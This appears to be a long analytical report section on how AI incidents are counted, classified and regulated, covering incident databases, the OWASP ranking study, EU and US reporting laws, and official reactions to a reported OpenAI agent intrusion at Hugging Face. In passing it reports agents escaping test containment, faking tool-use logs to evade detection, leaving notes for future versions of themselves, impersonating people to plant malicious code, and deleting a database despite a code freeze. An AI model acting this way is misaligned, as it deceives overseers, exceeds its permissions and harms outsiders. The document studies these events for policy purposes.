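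The same problem arises with disinformation. A model that never writes a false sentence can still summarise true news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times as much impact as false information. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. An email scanner, for example, can examine an attachment without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

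They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of what anyone does with them. They originally included intimate images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They also suggest that people go on treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were. A company could test a model, declare it safe and accept liability only if that guarantee failed.

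Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think this argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. If it applied just as strongly to every kind of harm, it would be hard to speak of a model failure at all. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply by Cullen (2024), argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

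The but-for test is also compatible with much of their argument. They insist that one must specify a context before asking whether something is safe, and the test does this because it applies to one particular event. A model failure in that event doesn't show that the model is unsafe everywhere.

OpenAI's later experiments support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since its models were far less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The answer to "is this model safe?" therefore depends heavily on the setup. The result also exposes a weakness in the distinction between model and infrastructure. A system prompt is part of the software around a model, but it works by changing what the model does, so an engineer who improves one could reasonably claim to have fixed either the model or the infrastructure.

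The UK institute's tests are a harder case for them. Context clearly mattered, because AISI had chosen the agents' access and made errors in some of their instructions. But the agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project had the kind of information that is missing in the phishing example. It could see the malicious code and had invented the false identities itself. According to Scientific American, when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. AISI could not establish whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person, but the agent had far more information than a model that only writes an email.

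The models also behaved differently in broadly the same environment, which suggests that safety does not depend on the environment alone. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, while five of the seven models took none in a combined 44 runs. Some of that difference may reflect ability rather than restraint, since a weaker model might have been unable to invent a convincing person or find a project to attack. The runs were also not independent of one another.

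Even so, the choice of model seems to have affected the risk to outsiders. AISI could have protected the maintainer by restricting internet access, whichever model it was testing and whatever had gone wrong in that model's training. But an organisation whose agent needs open internet access can't do that, so it has good reason to care which of the seven models it uses.

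## 2024 to 2026: what incident counts tell people who rank risks

The headlines about "rogue AI" lasted a few weeks, but incident databases keep the stories, and people who rank risks count them. The best-known totals don't separate model failures from infrastructure failures.

### How many incidents there are

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. By July 2026 the OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) had more than 1,500.

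The two totals count different things, and neither is the number of times AI has caused harm. The OECD's software groups news stories into clusters and includes hazards, where harm was only plausible, as well as incidents. It can also count an event more than once, as it did with the leak of Claude Code's source code, which has at least three entries. AIID can undercount, because some of its incident numbers cover several related events that journalists had combined into one story.

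The AI Incident Tracker published by MIT researchers isn't a third independent count, because it reclassifies incidents from AIID. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, its causal labels cover who or what caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional and when it arose. None of those labels shows whether a model or a database failed. Sidhu and colleagues also list the more basic, unsolved problem of whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many.

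### What people conclude from the totals

CSET used AIID's total in its October 2025 report on how AI causes harm. The database had added 279 incidents since the start of that year and more than 1,200 since its launch in 2020. CSET thought this surge suggested that current efforts to prevent harm might be falling short, but it also attributed the surge to wider use of AI. Wider use can raise the total even while the risk to each user falls, as would happen if the number of users doubled and incidents rose by half.

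AIID then grew from about 1,200 to about 1,500 incidents in the nine months to July 2026, roughly the pace CSET had described as a surge. Either incidents had stopped accelerating or the editors were adding records as fast as they could.

CSET also concluded that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. But these systems may appear often because companies have used so many of them for so long. To compare their risk with that of advanced models, CSET would have needed to know how much people used each kind. It did warn that AIID reflects press coverage and overrepresents incidents that attract attention.

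### Checking OWASP's list against 6,639 records

OWASP's list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models influences spending more directly, because organisations use it to decide which risks get a control, a test or a line in an audit. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared an expert ranking of those risks with records of real incidents. Both help to lead the OWASP project, but they published the analysis as their own work.

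Of the 6,639 records used, 6,297 came from CVE and two other databases of software vulnerabilities, and read like patch notes. The other 342 read like news and came from AIAAIC, which relies mainly on the press.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently read each record and assigned it to one of 20 risk categories, or to none. Lambros and Wilson treated a unanimous vote as the most reliable, a two-to-one vote as less reliable, and a three-way split as a sign that the record was ambiguous.

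One person then labelled 1,200 of the records by hand before seeing the models' votes. After seeing them, the reviewer still overruled the models' consensus on 553 records, or 46%. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose "prompt injection", but only 13% of the time when they chose "vector and embedding weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical indexes that some applications search for relevant text. The records they wrongly put in that category were often about poisoned data.

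Some of the confusion arose because the categories overlapped. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie is misinformation, but it is also "weaponised" use of AI, and it may have got past a safety filter by using video instead of text. OWASP's working group had a separate category for each of these, and the models had to assign the video to only one.

Lambros and Wilson therefore corrected the counts. In its simplest form, the correction is

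*T* = *N* × *p* ÷ *r*,

where *N* is the number of records the models put in a category, *p* is the share of those that belong there (precision) and *r* is the share of all the true cases that the models found (recall). If the models put 100 records in a category, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%, about 50 of the records belong there. Those 50 are a quarter of the true total, which is 200.

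This works well when someone has measured precision (*p*) and recall (*r*). For the AIAAIC records, Lambros and Wilson had not measured precision, or directly measured recall in 16 of the 20 categories. They assumed precision was around 50% and recall around 1%. Under the simple formula, each AIAAIC record in those 16 categories would then represent about 50 real incidents. Their full model treats both assumptions as very uncertain, which is one reason many of its estimated ranks span ten places or more. Even so, a few hundred press reports can have a large effect on a ranking built mostly from security advisories.

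The models also left 2,394 records uncategorised. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real AI harms that don't involve a weakness in a language model, such as biased hiring tools. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must have come from the vulnerability databases. Lambros and Wilson searched those databases for AI-related keywords, and many of the results were probably ordinary flaws in software that mentioned AI. They also write elsewhere that their base classifier never left a record uncategorised, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,394.

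### Whether the ranking held

The experts and the incidents disagreed about several risks.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponised use of AI | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson used Cohen's kappa to measure the overall agreement between the two rankings. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be due to chance.

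Memory poisoning and MCP probably have low incident counts because the threats are new and few incidents have become public. For prompt injection, Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against it actively, so fewer attacks succeed. That may be part of the reason, but researchers have broken most published defences. The models may also have classified some injections by their results, since each record could have only one category. For example, using a prompt injection to steal customer data is both an injection and a disclosure of sensitive information. Sensitive information disclosure ranked near the top of both lists.

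Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust, meaning that a different classifier would not have changed the result. They had four language models relabel a test set, and none was as accurate as their existing classifier. That classifier's ordering of the risks was also close to the ordering from the hand labels, with a correlation of 0.92. However, three of the four models had also voted in the original classification, and the researchers used one person's labels both to calibrate the classifier and to test it.

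This shows that the incident ranking is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that incidents support the experts' view. The incidents were also unlikely to overturn that view, because the combined ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a survey of about 29 practitioners. OWASP's official list, published in August 2026, starts with prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, which also led the combined ranking.

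### What the press-based records contain

A company that used only AIID would get different priorities. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 AIID incidents from May to November 2025 into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable output for 36 (27%) and supply-chain problems for 7 (5%). The other six categories accounted for the remaining 9.

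Huwyler intends the categories to help companies estimate their losses from AI and decide how much money to hold in reserve. But "misuse" is too broad for that, because it includes deepfakes, disinformation, jailbreaks, prompt injections and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A company that can block unapproved tools on its own network still can't stop a stranger from making a deepfake of its chief executive. Anyone setting a budget would need to know how many of the 81 incidents were of each type.

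The paper's methods and results sections also contradict each other. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable output and bias as the most common failures, while the results section covers less than six months and ranks misuse first. The percentages are best treated as a rough description of what AIID was recording in late 2025.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared the AI Incident Database (AIID) with what AI companies ask outsiders to report. Many software companies publish rules for security researchers who find flaws, and some pay a reward, called a *bug bounty*. Of 264 AI companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their rules.

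Those that mentioned AI accepted reports of familiar security problems. They accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine mentions and of faulty authorisation in all eight. But they accepted reports of jailbreaking in only 3 of 11 mentions, and of hallucination (false information that a model presents as fact) in only 1 of 7.

Piao and colleagues then looked at about 320 AIID incidents involving these companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%. Together they accounted for 41%, yet only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about such problems.

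Part of this mismatch has a sensible reason. Bug bounties work best for faults that an engineer can reproduce and repair, and OpenAI said in its rules that problems with a model's behaviour often can't be "fixed directly". A company may exclude misinformation from its bounty and still have a large team working on it. Piao and colleagues could not see such internal work, and recommend that companies at least track these problems separately.

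### Why the source affects the priorities

Journalists look for events that readers will care about and can understand, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or a deepfake of a politician. Security advisories exist mainly to tell people which software to update, so they tend to cover flaws that someone can describe precisely and patch. Piao and colleagues point out that companies may also fix technical flaws quietly, without the press ever hearing of them.

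A misconfiguration at a single company can be missing from both news reports and advisories. The wrong storage setting at Chat & Ask AI made the news because it exposed 300 million messages. A similar mistake at a smaller firm might not interest a reporter, and other companies would not need an advisory, because they would have nothing to patch. Counts from either source could therefore understate ordinary insecurity around AI products, although nobody knows by how much.

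*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sources matter. It catalogues 487 public disclosures involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, and records how each event became public and whether it had harmed anyone.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
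| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Security researcher's report of a weakness | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

How harmful agent failures appear depends on how readers learn about them. Someone who read only researchers' reports could conclude that agents have many weaknesses but almost never hurt anyone, while someone who read only about failures in real use could conclude that nearly every failure does damage.

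A single source can also change the share of cases that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues' main sample contains 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted, and 24% of them involved actual harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336, none of them harmful, and without it the share rises to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as failure rates or using them to rank vendors. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

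### An invented example with 100 records

Suppose a company has filed 100 records of problems with its AI assistants under "AI incident". This year it can afford either to retrain and test the model or to tighten access controls, but not both. A director who sees "100 AI incidents" is likely to choose retraining and testing.

An analyst then applies the but-for test to each record. The model alone failed in 20 cases, the infrastructure alone failed in 50, and the other 30 would not have happened unless both had failed. If we assume for simplicity that every infrastructure failure was a case of excessive access, a perfect model would have prevented 50 incidents (20 + 30) and perfect access controls would have prevented 80 (50 + 30), so the director chose the less useful project by relying on the pooled count.

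The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose the security team keeps the records and labels all 100 cases "security incidents", which makes access controls look like the obvious purchase. But 50 of them are jailbreaks in which a chatbot wrote something dangerous without touching any private data, and access controls would not have helped with those.

| | Filed as "AI incidents" | Filed as "security incidents" |
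|---|---|---|
| Model failure only | 20 | 50 |
| Infrastructure failure only | 50 | 20 |
| Mixed failure | 30 | 30 |
| **Prevented by a perfect model** | **50** | **80** |
| **Prevented by perfect access controls** | **80** | **50** |
| Project the label suggests | Model | Access controls |

The mixed failures count towards both projects, so which project prevents more failures depends only on whether there are more pure model failures or pure infrastructure failures.

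Imperfect repairs can reverse the answer again. If retraining stopped only half of the model's failures, it would prevent 40 of the "security incidents" instead of 80, while reliable access controls would still prevent 50. One leak of 40,000 customer records may also matter more than 50 rude answers. A count by cause is a better starting point than a pooled count, but the company still has to estimate how well each repair works and how bad each incident was.

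Surveys can pool different failures too. If a survey asked companies whether an AI agent had ever "gone rogue", Jason Lemkin would probably say yes, because that is how he described the Replit agent that deleted his database. Amazon might say no about Kiro, because it blamed a misconfigured role for the deletion of an AWS environment. Yet the evidence points to a mixed failure in both cases. A more useful survey would ask what the agent did, whether anyone had forbidden it, and what access the agent had. It also matters who paid for the survey, since a company that sells agent controls benefits from a high number.

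### Proposals for recording causes

Several groups have proposed records that would let people count incidents by cause. Bieringer and colleagues designed a scheme for AI security incidents, which the European standards body ETSI has chosen as the basis for a reporting standard. It separates the weakness from the incident, because one weakness can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses.

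The weakness form covers the model's type and version, its intended use, and the origin of its data, weights and code. It also records whether the attack targeted only the model, which is close to the distinction between model and infrastructure failures. The incident form covers who had access to the model and its data, what security measures were in place, and whether the attacker got around them. It also records the attacker's intent, the harm, and whether the event affected the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

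To test the scheme, three of its designers independently described the same five incidents. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two people shared by the number at least one of them had used. The average was 0.71, compared with around 0.55 between people and ChatGPT. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the coders already knew the scheme from designing it. Some of the experts they consulted also found the scheme bureaucratic, because it asks for information that a reporter may not have or a company may not want to share.

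An article on the OECD's AI website, which gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, considers how such security records should fit with the OECD's broader framework for reporting AI incidents. One option is to exclude security incidents explicitly. The article favours the other option, which is to keep the common fields and add some that apply only when security is involved, such as a classification of the vulnerability.

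The argument for treating security differently is mostly about secrecy. Publishing the details of a robot accident that injured someone helps other people avoid the same accident, but publishing a weakness that few attackers know about before a repair is ready could help more of them use it. The article also calls for a clear way to turn a safety report into a security report, because it may not be obvious at first that an incident reveals a vulnerability.

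This would improve the handling of attacks, but it wouldn't separate models from infrastructure, since a jailbreak and a break-in through a stolen password would both be security incidents.

In 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for incidents involving agents that comes closer to an accident investigation. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, an investigator looks for three types of cause: *system factors*, such as the model's training; *contextual factors*, such as prompt injections and the tools the agent could use; and *cognitive errors*, such as misunderstanding a request. The framework also specifies which logs an investigator needs to decide among them.

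But even this framework groups a hostile instruction with excessive tool access, so an investigator would still need something like the but-for test to judge each separately.

The registry by Kumar and colleagues, whose records run to 5 September 2026, has fields designed for incidents involving AI agents. One field records whether the agent acted, the AI was the target of an attack, or a person acted on the AI's output. Others cover how independently the agent was working, what triggered the event and what safeguards the source mentions. Each record must include a supporting quotation, and the fields can be marked "unknown". A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people would agree if they labelled the records independently.

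### Replit's deleted database under two schemes

The deletion of Lemkin's database was a mixed failure, because the agent ignored a code freeze and Replit had not separated the live database from the development copy. Kumar and colleagues list it in their registry as actual harm by a "semi-autonomous" agent, since the agent ran several important commands without approval during a task Lemkin gave it. The other entries in this table follow from the two schemes' instructions. Bieringer and colleagues' scheme doesn't yet cover agents, so applying it to the Replit incident stretches it somewhat.

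| Question | Agent Incident Registry | Bieringer and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | The agent | No specific field |
| Was there an attacker? | No | No |
| How independent was the agent? | Semi-autonomous | No specific field |
| What was the effect? | Actual harm | Lost data, so integrity and availability suffered |
| Which safeguard failed? | The code freeze | The code freeze, which nothing enforced |
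| What could the agent reach? | Unknown | No specific field |

The last row matters most for deciding what to repair, and neither scheme handles it well. Kumar and colleagues' registry lists tool access as unknown in all 487 records because their sources don't provide it reliably. Bieringer and colleagues have a field for access, but it records who could reach the model and its data, while the problem at Replit was what the model could reach.

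A careful annotator could note under "security measures" or in the comments that the databases were not separated, but someone who only counted the records might still conclude that Replit's problem was just an agent disobeying instructions.

### Whether anyone has misdirected money or attention

None of these studies shows that a misleading count led a company or government to spend money on the wrong repair. Piao and colleagues come closest, but they conclude only that there is "potentially some misalignment" between companies' reporting rules and public incidents. They compared policies with press reports and did not check whether budgets matched harm.

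Of 33 bug bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, 9 paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less. Companies therefore disagree about how much AI flaws are worth to them. We can't tell which of them is right, because nobody has compared the payments with the damage they prevented.

Ranked lists probably direct some attention. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two large platforms for reporting flaws, have added the AI categories from OWASP's list to their own classifications, so researchers can choose them when they submit a report. But to show that the list misdirected attention, someone would need to identify a decision that relied on it and show that a different decision would have prevented more harm.

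The best-documented gap is in testing. InjecAgent, a widely known test of agents' security, has 1,054 cases, and Kumar and colleagues found that all of them involve prompt injection by an attacker. Their registry contains 92 failures with no attacker. InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, so this isn't a mistake. But a company that relied on that test alone wouldn't find out whether its agent might delete a database that nobody had asked it to touch.

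## Reporting laws and official investigations up to December 2026

Incident databases contain only what companies, researchers and journalists choose to publish. A reporting law can force a company to disclose an event, but only if the event fits the law's definition. The newer AI laws mostly define incidents by the harm they cause and seldom distinguish model failures from infrastructure failures.

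### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
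- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers the whole system, so a model failure or an infrastructure failure could lead to any of these results. The word "indirectly" broadens it further. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a doctor who makes the wrong decision after a system misreads a medical image.

An exposed chat database could fall under the third result, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but only if the database counts as part of the AI system. The AI Incident Database's editors would face the same question over Chat & Ask AI. For most chatbots the answer makes no practical difference, because Article 73 requires reports only for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A leak from a hiring tool like McDonald's could therefore have to be reported in the EU, even though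 an identical leak from an ordinary chatbot would not.

The provider of a high-risk system must report to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU AI Act scheduled the duty to report incidents in high-risk systems, set out in Article 73, for August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left Article 73 unchanged, but the reporting duty has little effect until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply.

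### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also secure the model and the computers that hold it. Both duties have applied since August 2025.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

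The five-day category adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's list of harms doesn't mention. It covers cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. The bracketed term covers both theft of the weights and a model copying itself.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers the July intrusion. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* treats it as covered, which is plausible under the code because OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part.

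### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
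2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

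The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds, and no one has suggested damage approaching a billion dollars. The incident comes closer to the fourth kind. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that agents had faked records of their tool use and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the argument would be about whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

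*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, concludes that the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. It adds that these laws require little more than a summary even when an incident qualifies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. In New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The broader version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's package store, which its agents turned into a route to the internet, would have fitted that description fairly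 well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

### Laws written for ordinary breaches

Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, defines a *personal data breach* as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This definition applies whether or not AI was involved. The organisation in charge of the data must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72-hour deadline applied in Italy's case over the ChatGPT leak. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high.

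NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers essential services and many digital companies. If an incident causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, a covered company must submit an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

American states have data-breach laws too, but these usually cover only listed kinds of data, such as Social Security and bank account numbers. A conversation about suicide may not be covered, even though many people would consider it more sensitive than a card number.

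The table below shows how the laws apply to three events: a chatbot company leaving its users' conversations exposed, a jailbreak that does no known harm, and a hacking test in which a model enters another company's systems.

| Law | Exposed chat database | Jailbreak with no known harm | Test intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the system is high-risk and the leak breaches fundamental-rights law | No | Normally no, because testing before release is exempt |
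| EU AI Act and code, most capable models | Probably not, because the model played no part | No | Arguably: the developer tells the AI Office within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Probably not, unless it injures someone or the model's deception shows a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| GDPR | Yes, if people are at risk: the company tells the data protection authority within 72 hours | No | The company that the model entered reports, if the intrusion put people's data at risk |
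| NIS2 | Only if the law covers the company and the damage is considerable | No | The company that the model entered reports, on the same conditions |

None of these laws requires anyone to report the jailbreak itself. That is sensible when a chatbot swears at a customer, but less obviously right when a new technique gets a leading model to help with any request, because nothing has to be reported until somebody uses the technique.

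In the test intrusion, the older laws put the duty to report on the victim, which knows least about why the model attacked. Events followed that pattern. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. A month later, Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress did not name any agency the company had told.

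### Theft and loss of control under one duty

SB 53 and the EU code both put the theft of a model alongside the loss of control over one. The lawmakers had a good reason to do this, though a headline that did the same might be confused. A dangerous model that is stolen or gets out by itself may end up running where its developer can't supervise it or switch it off, so an emergency service needs to know about both. SB 53 also lists them as separate kinds of incident, so a report should make clear which one happened.

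That separation could still disappear when California publishes the results. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. A single total would combine different kinds of incident, which the office could easily avoid by counting each of the law's four categories separately. But if only one or two companies report in a year, a breakdown might reveal who they were.

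### Reports that would have come too late

OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, faster than any of these laws would have required. A report several weeks earlier would have been more useful, but no outside company had yet been harmed, and the harm-based definitions did not apply.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents in a test were reaching other parts of its network. If a law had required notice of failed containment within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to file a report by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. Filing a report would not have stopped the tests unless an agency had read it, understood it and acted.

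That agency would probably be CAISI. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts CAISI's annual funding at about $10 million and its British counterpart's at about $88 million.

In early July, OpenAI reported the flaw its agents had exploited to JFrog, which makes the package store and could fix it. Software companies have reported such flaws to one another for decades. There was no comparable recipient for a report on the agents' behaviour because, as Covino and colleagues note, federal law did not require anyone to report on internal models or incidents involving them.

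The Trump administration has since tried to fill this gap. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and fix incidents immediately. An announcement is weaker than a statute, and the mandate's effect will depend on its legal authority and on what it counts as an incident. Requiring immediate action will achieve little if a company can decide that nothing reportable has happened.

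### What officials called the intrusion

Officials began writing to OpenAI within ten days of its disclosure. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They wanted to know how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. They also noted that attackers can overcome a model's guardrails, while defenders who need its help may be refused. Hugging Face had reported this difficulty during the attack, according to Covino and colleagues. Training models to refuse more hacking requests could therefore leave future victims worse off.

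In their letter of 3 August, the 15 attorneys general described both faults, the failed isolation and the filters that OpenAI had switched off, but their offices chose different headlines. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) referred to an "AI Breach and Hacking", while *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) used "AI Security Breach".

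Alabama then opened its own investigation, which the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) as a response to a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach". In the same press release, Attorney General Steve Marshall called the event an "AI lab leak" and warned of "rogue AI".

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, connected the intrusion to warnings that AI could kill everyone, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, wrote that month of a "rogue operation". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic,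 OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

| Who asked (2026) | Label | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 31 July | Models "escaping a testing environment" | A briefing on test security and the limits of guardrails |
| 15 attorneys general, 3 August | "AI Breach and Hacking" or "AI Security Breach" | Preservation of 11 categories of records, and an end to the hacking tests until OpenAI could run them safely |
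| 29 House members, 10 August | "Cybersecurity incident" | The logs, and answers to 23 questions |
| Alabama, 24 August | "Data breach", "AI lab leak" and "rogue AI" | 16 requests about the intrusion, the tests and earlier incidents |
| Hawley, September | Existential risk | Answers to 16 questions, internal communications and the reasons for leaders' decisions |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | "Rogue operation" | Answers about other incidents, limits on the outside audit and the monitoring of newer models |
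| FTC, 14 October | Risk to consumers | Documents on incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies |

At least two more states followed with subpoenas. California's attorney general served one as part of a wider investigation into "cybersecurity risks" from OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another from Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year before.

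Not every investigation of OpenAI was a response to the intrusion. New York's attorney general served a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states on 12 June, a month before the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) lists the subjects of that investigation as advertising, health data, children and other matters. Similarly, a group of states filed a lawsuit on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, accusing OpenAI of misleading users about how safe its chatbot is.

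### Whether the label changed the questions

Alabama's investigators mostly did not ask whose personal data had leaked, as they should have if the label "data breach" had steered them. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains one request about "damage, harm, and loss" to any person, and none that singles out personal data. The office asked for a list of the networks and credentials involved, which would suit an infrastructure failure, but also for everything about the unreleased model and for notes that an agent reportedly left for future versions of itself. An Alabamian who read "data breach" might have wondered whether to change a password, while the state's lawyers were asking how agents tried to free themselves from OpenAI's constraints.

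The questions in the congressional letters are just as hard to predict from the labels the lawmakers used. The 29 House members called the event a "cybersecurity incident", but in the questions published by Representative Casar's office (2026), they asked what objective the agent had and why it acquired that objective. They also requested the task prompt, the scoring incentives and the models' written reasoning. An engineer investigating a stolen password would need none of these. Hawley used the most alarming label, yet CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that he asked for the reasoning behind OpenAI's leaders' decisions, much as a critic of the word "rogue" would. Blumenthal used "rogue" repeatedly, but he asked when OpenAI had told its board's safety committee about the event and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

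An investigator's legal powers are a better guide to what is being investigated, and neither Alabama nor the FTC needs to decide whether a model was misaligned. Alabama was enforcing a law against deceptive trade practices, so it had reason to ask what OpenAI did to keep its tests safe and who suffered losses. Curi reported that the FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages each and include marketing materials. Those materials are relevant because a company can break consumer law by promising more safety than it delivers.

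The label may matter more when an investigator assigns blame. Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Nguyen and colleagues, who want investigators to start with management, argue that companies would like officials to treat liability as a new and difficult question. Hawley's question implies that it is, but he had already called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless", a conventional accusation against people.

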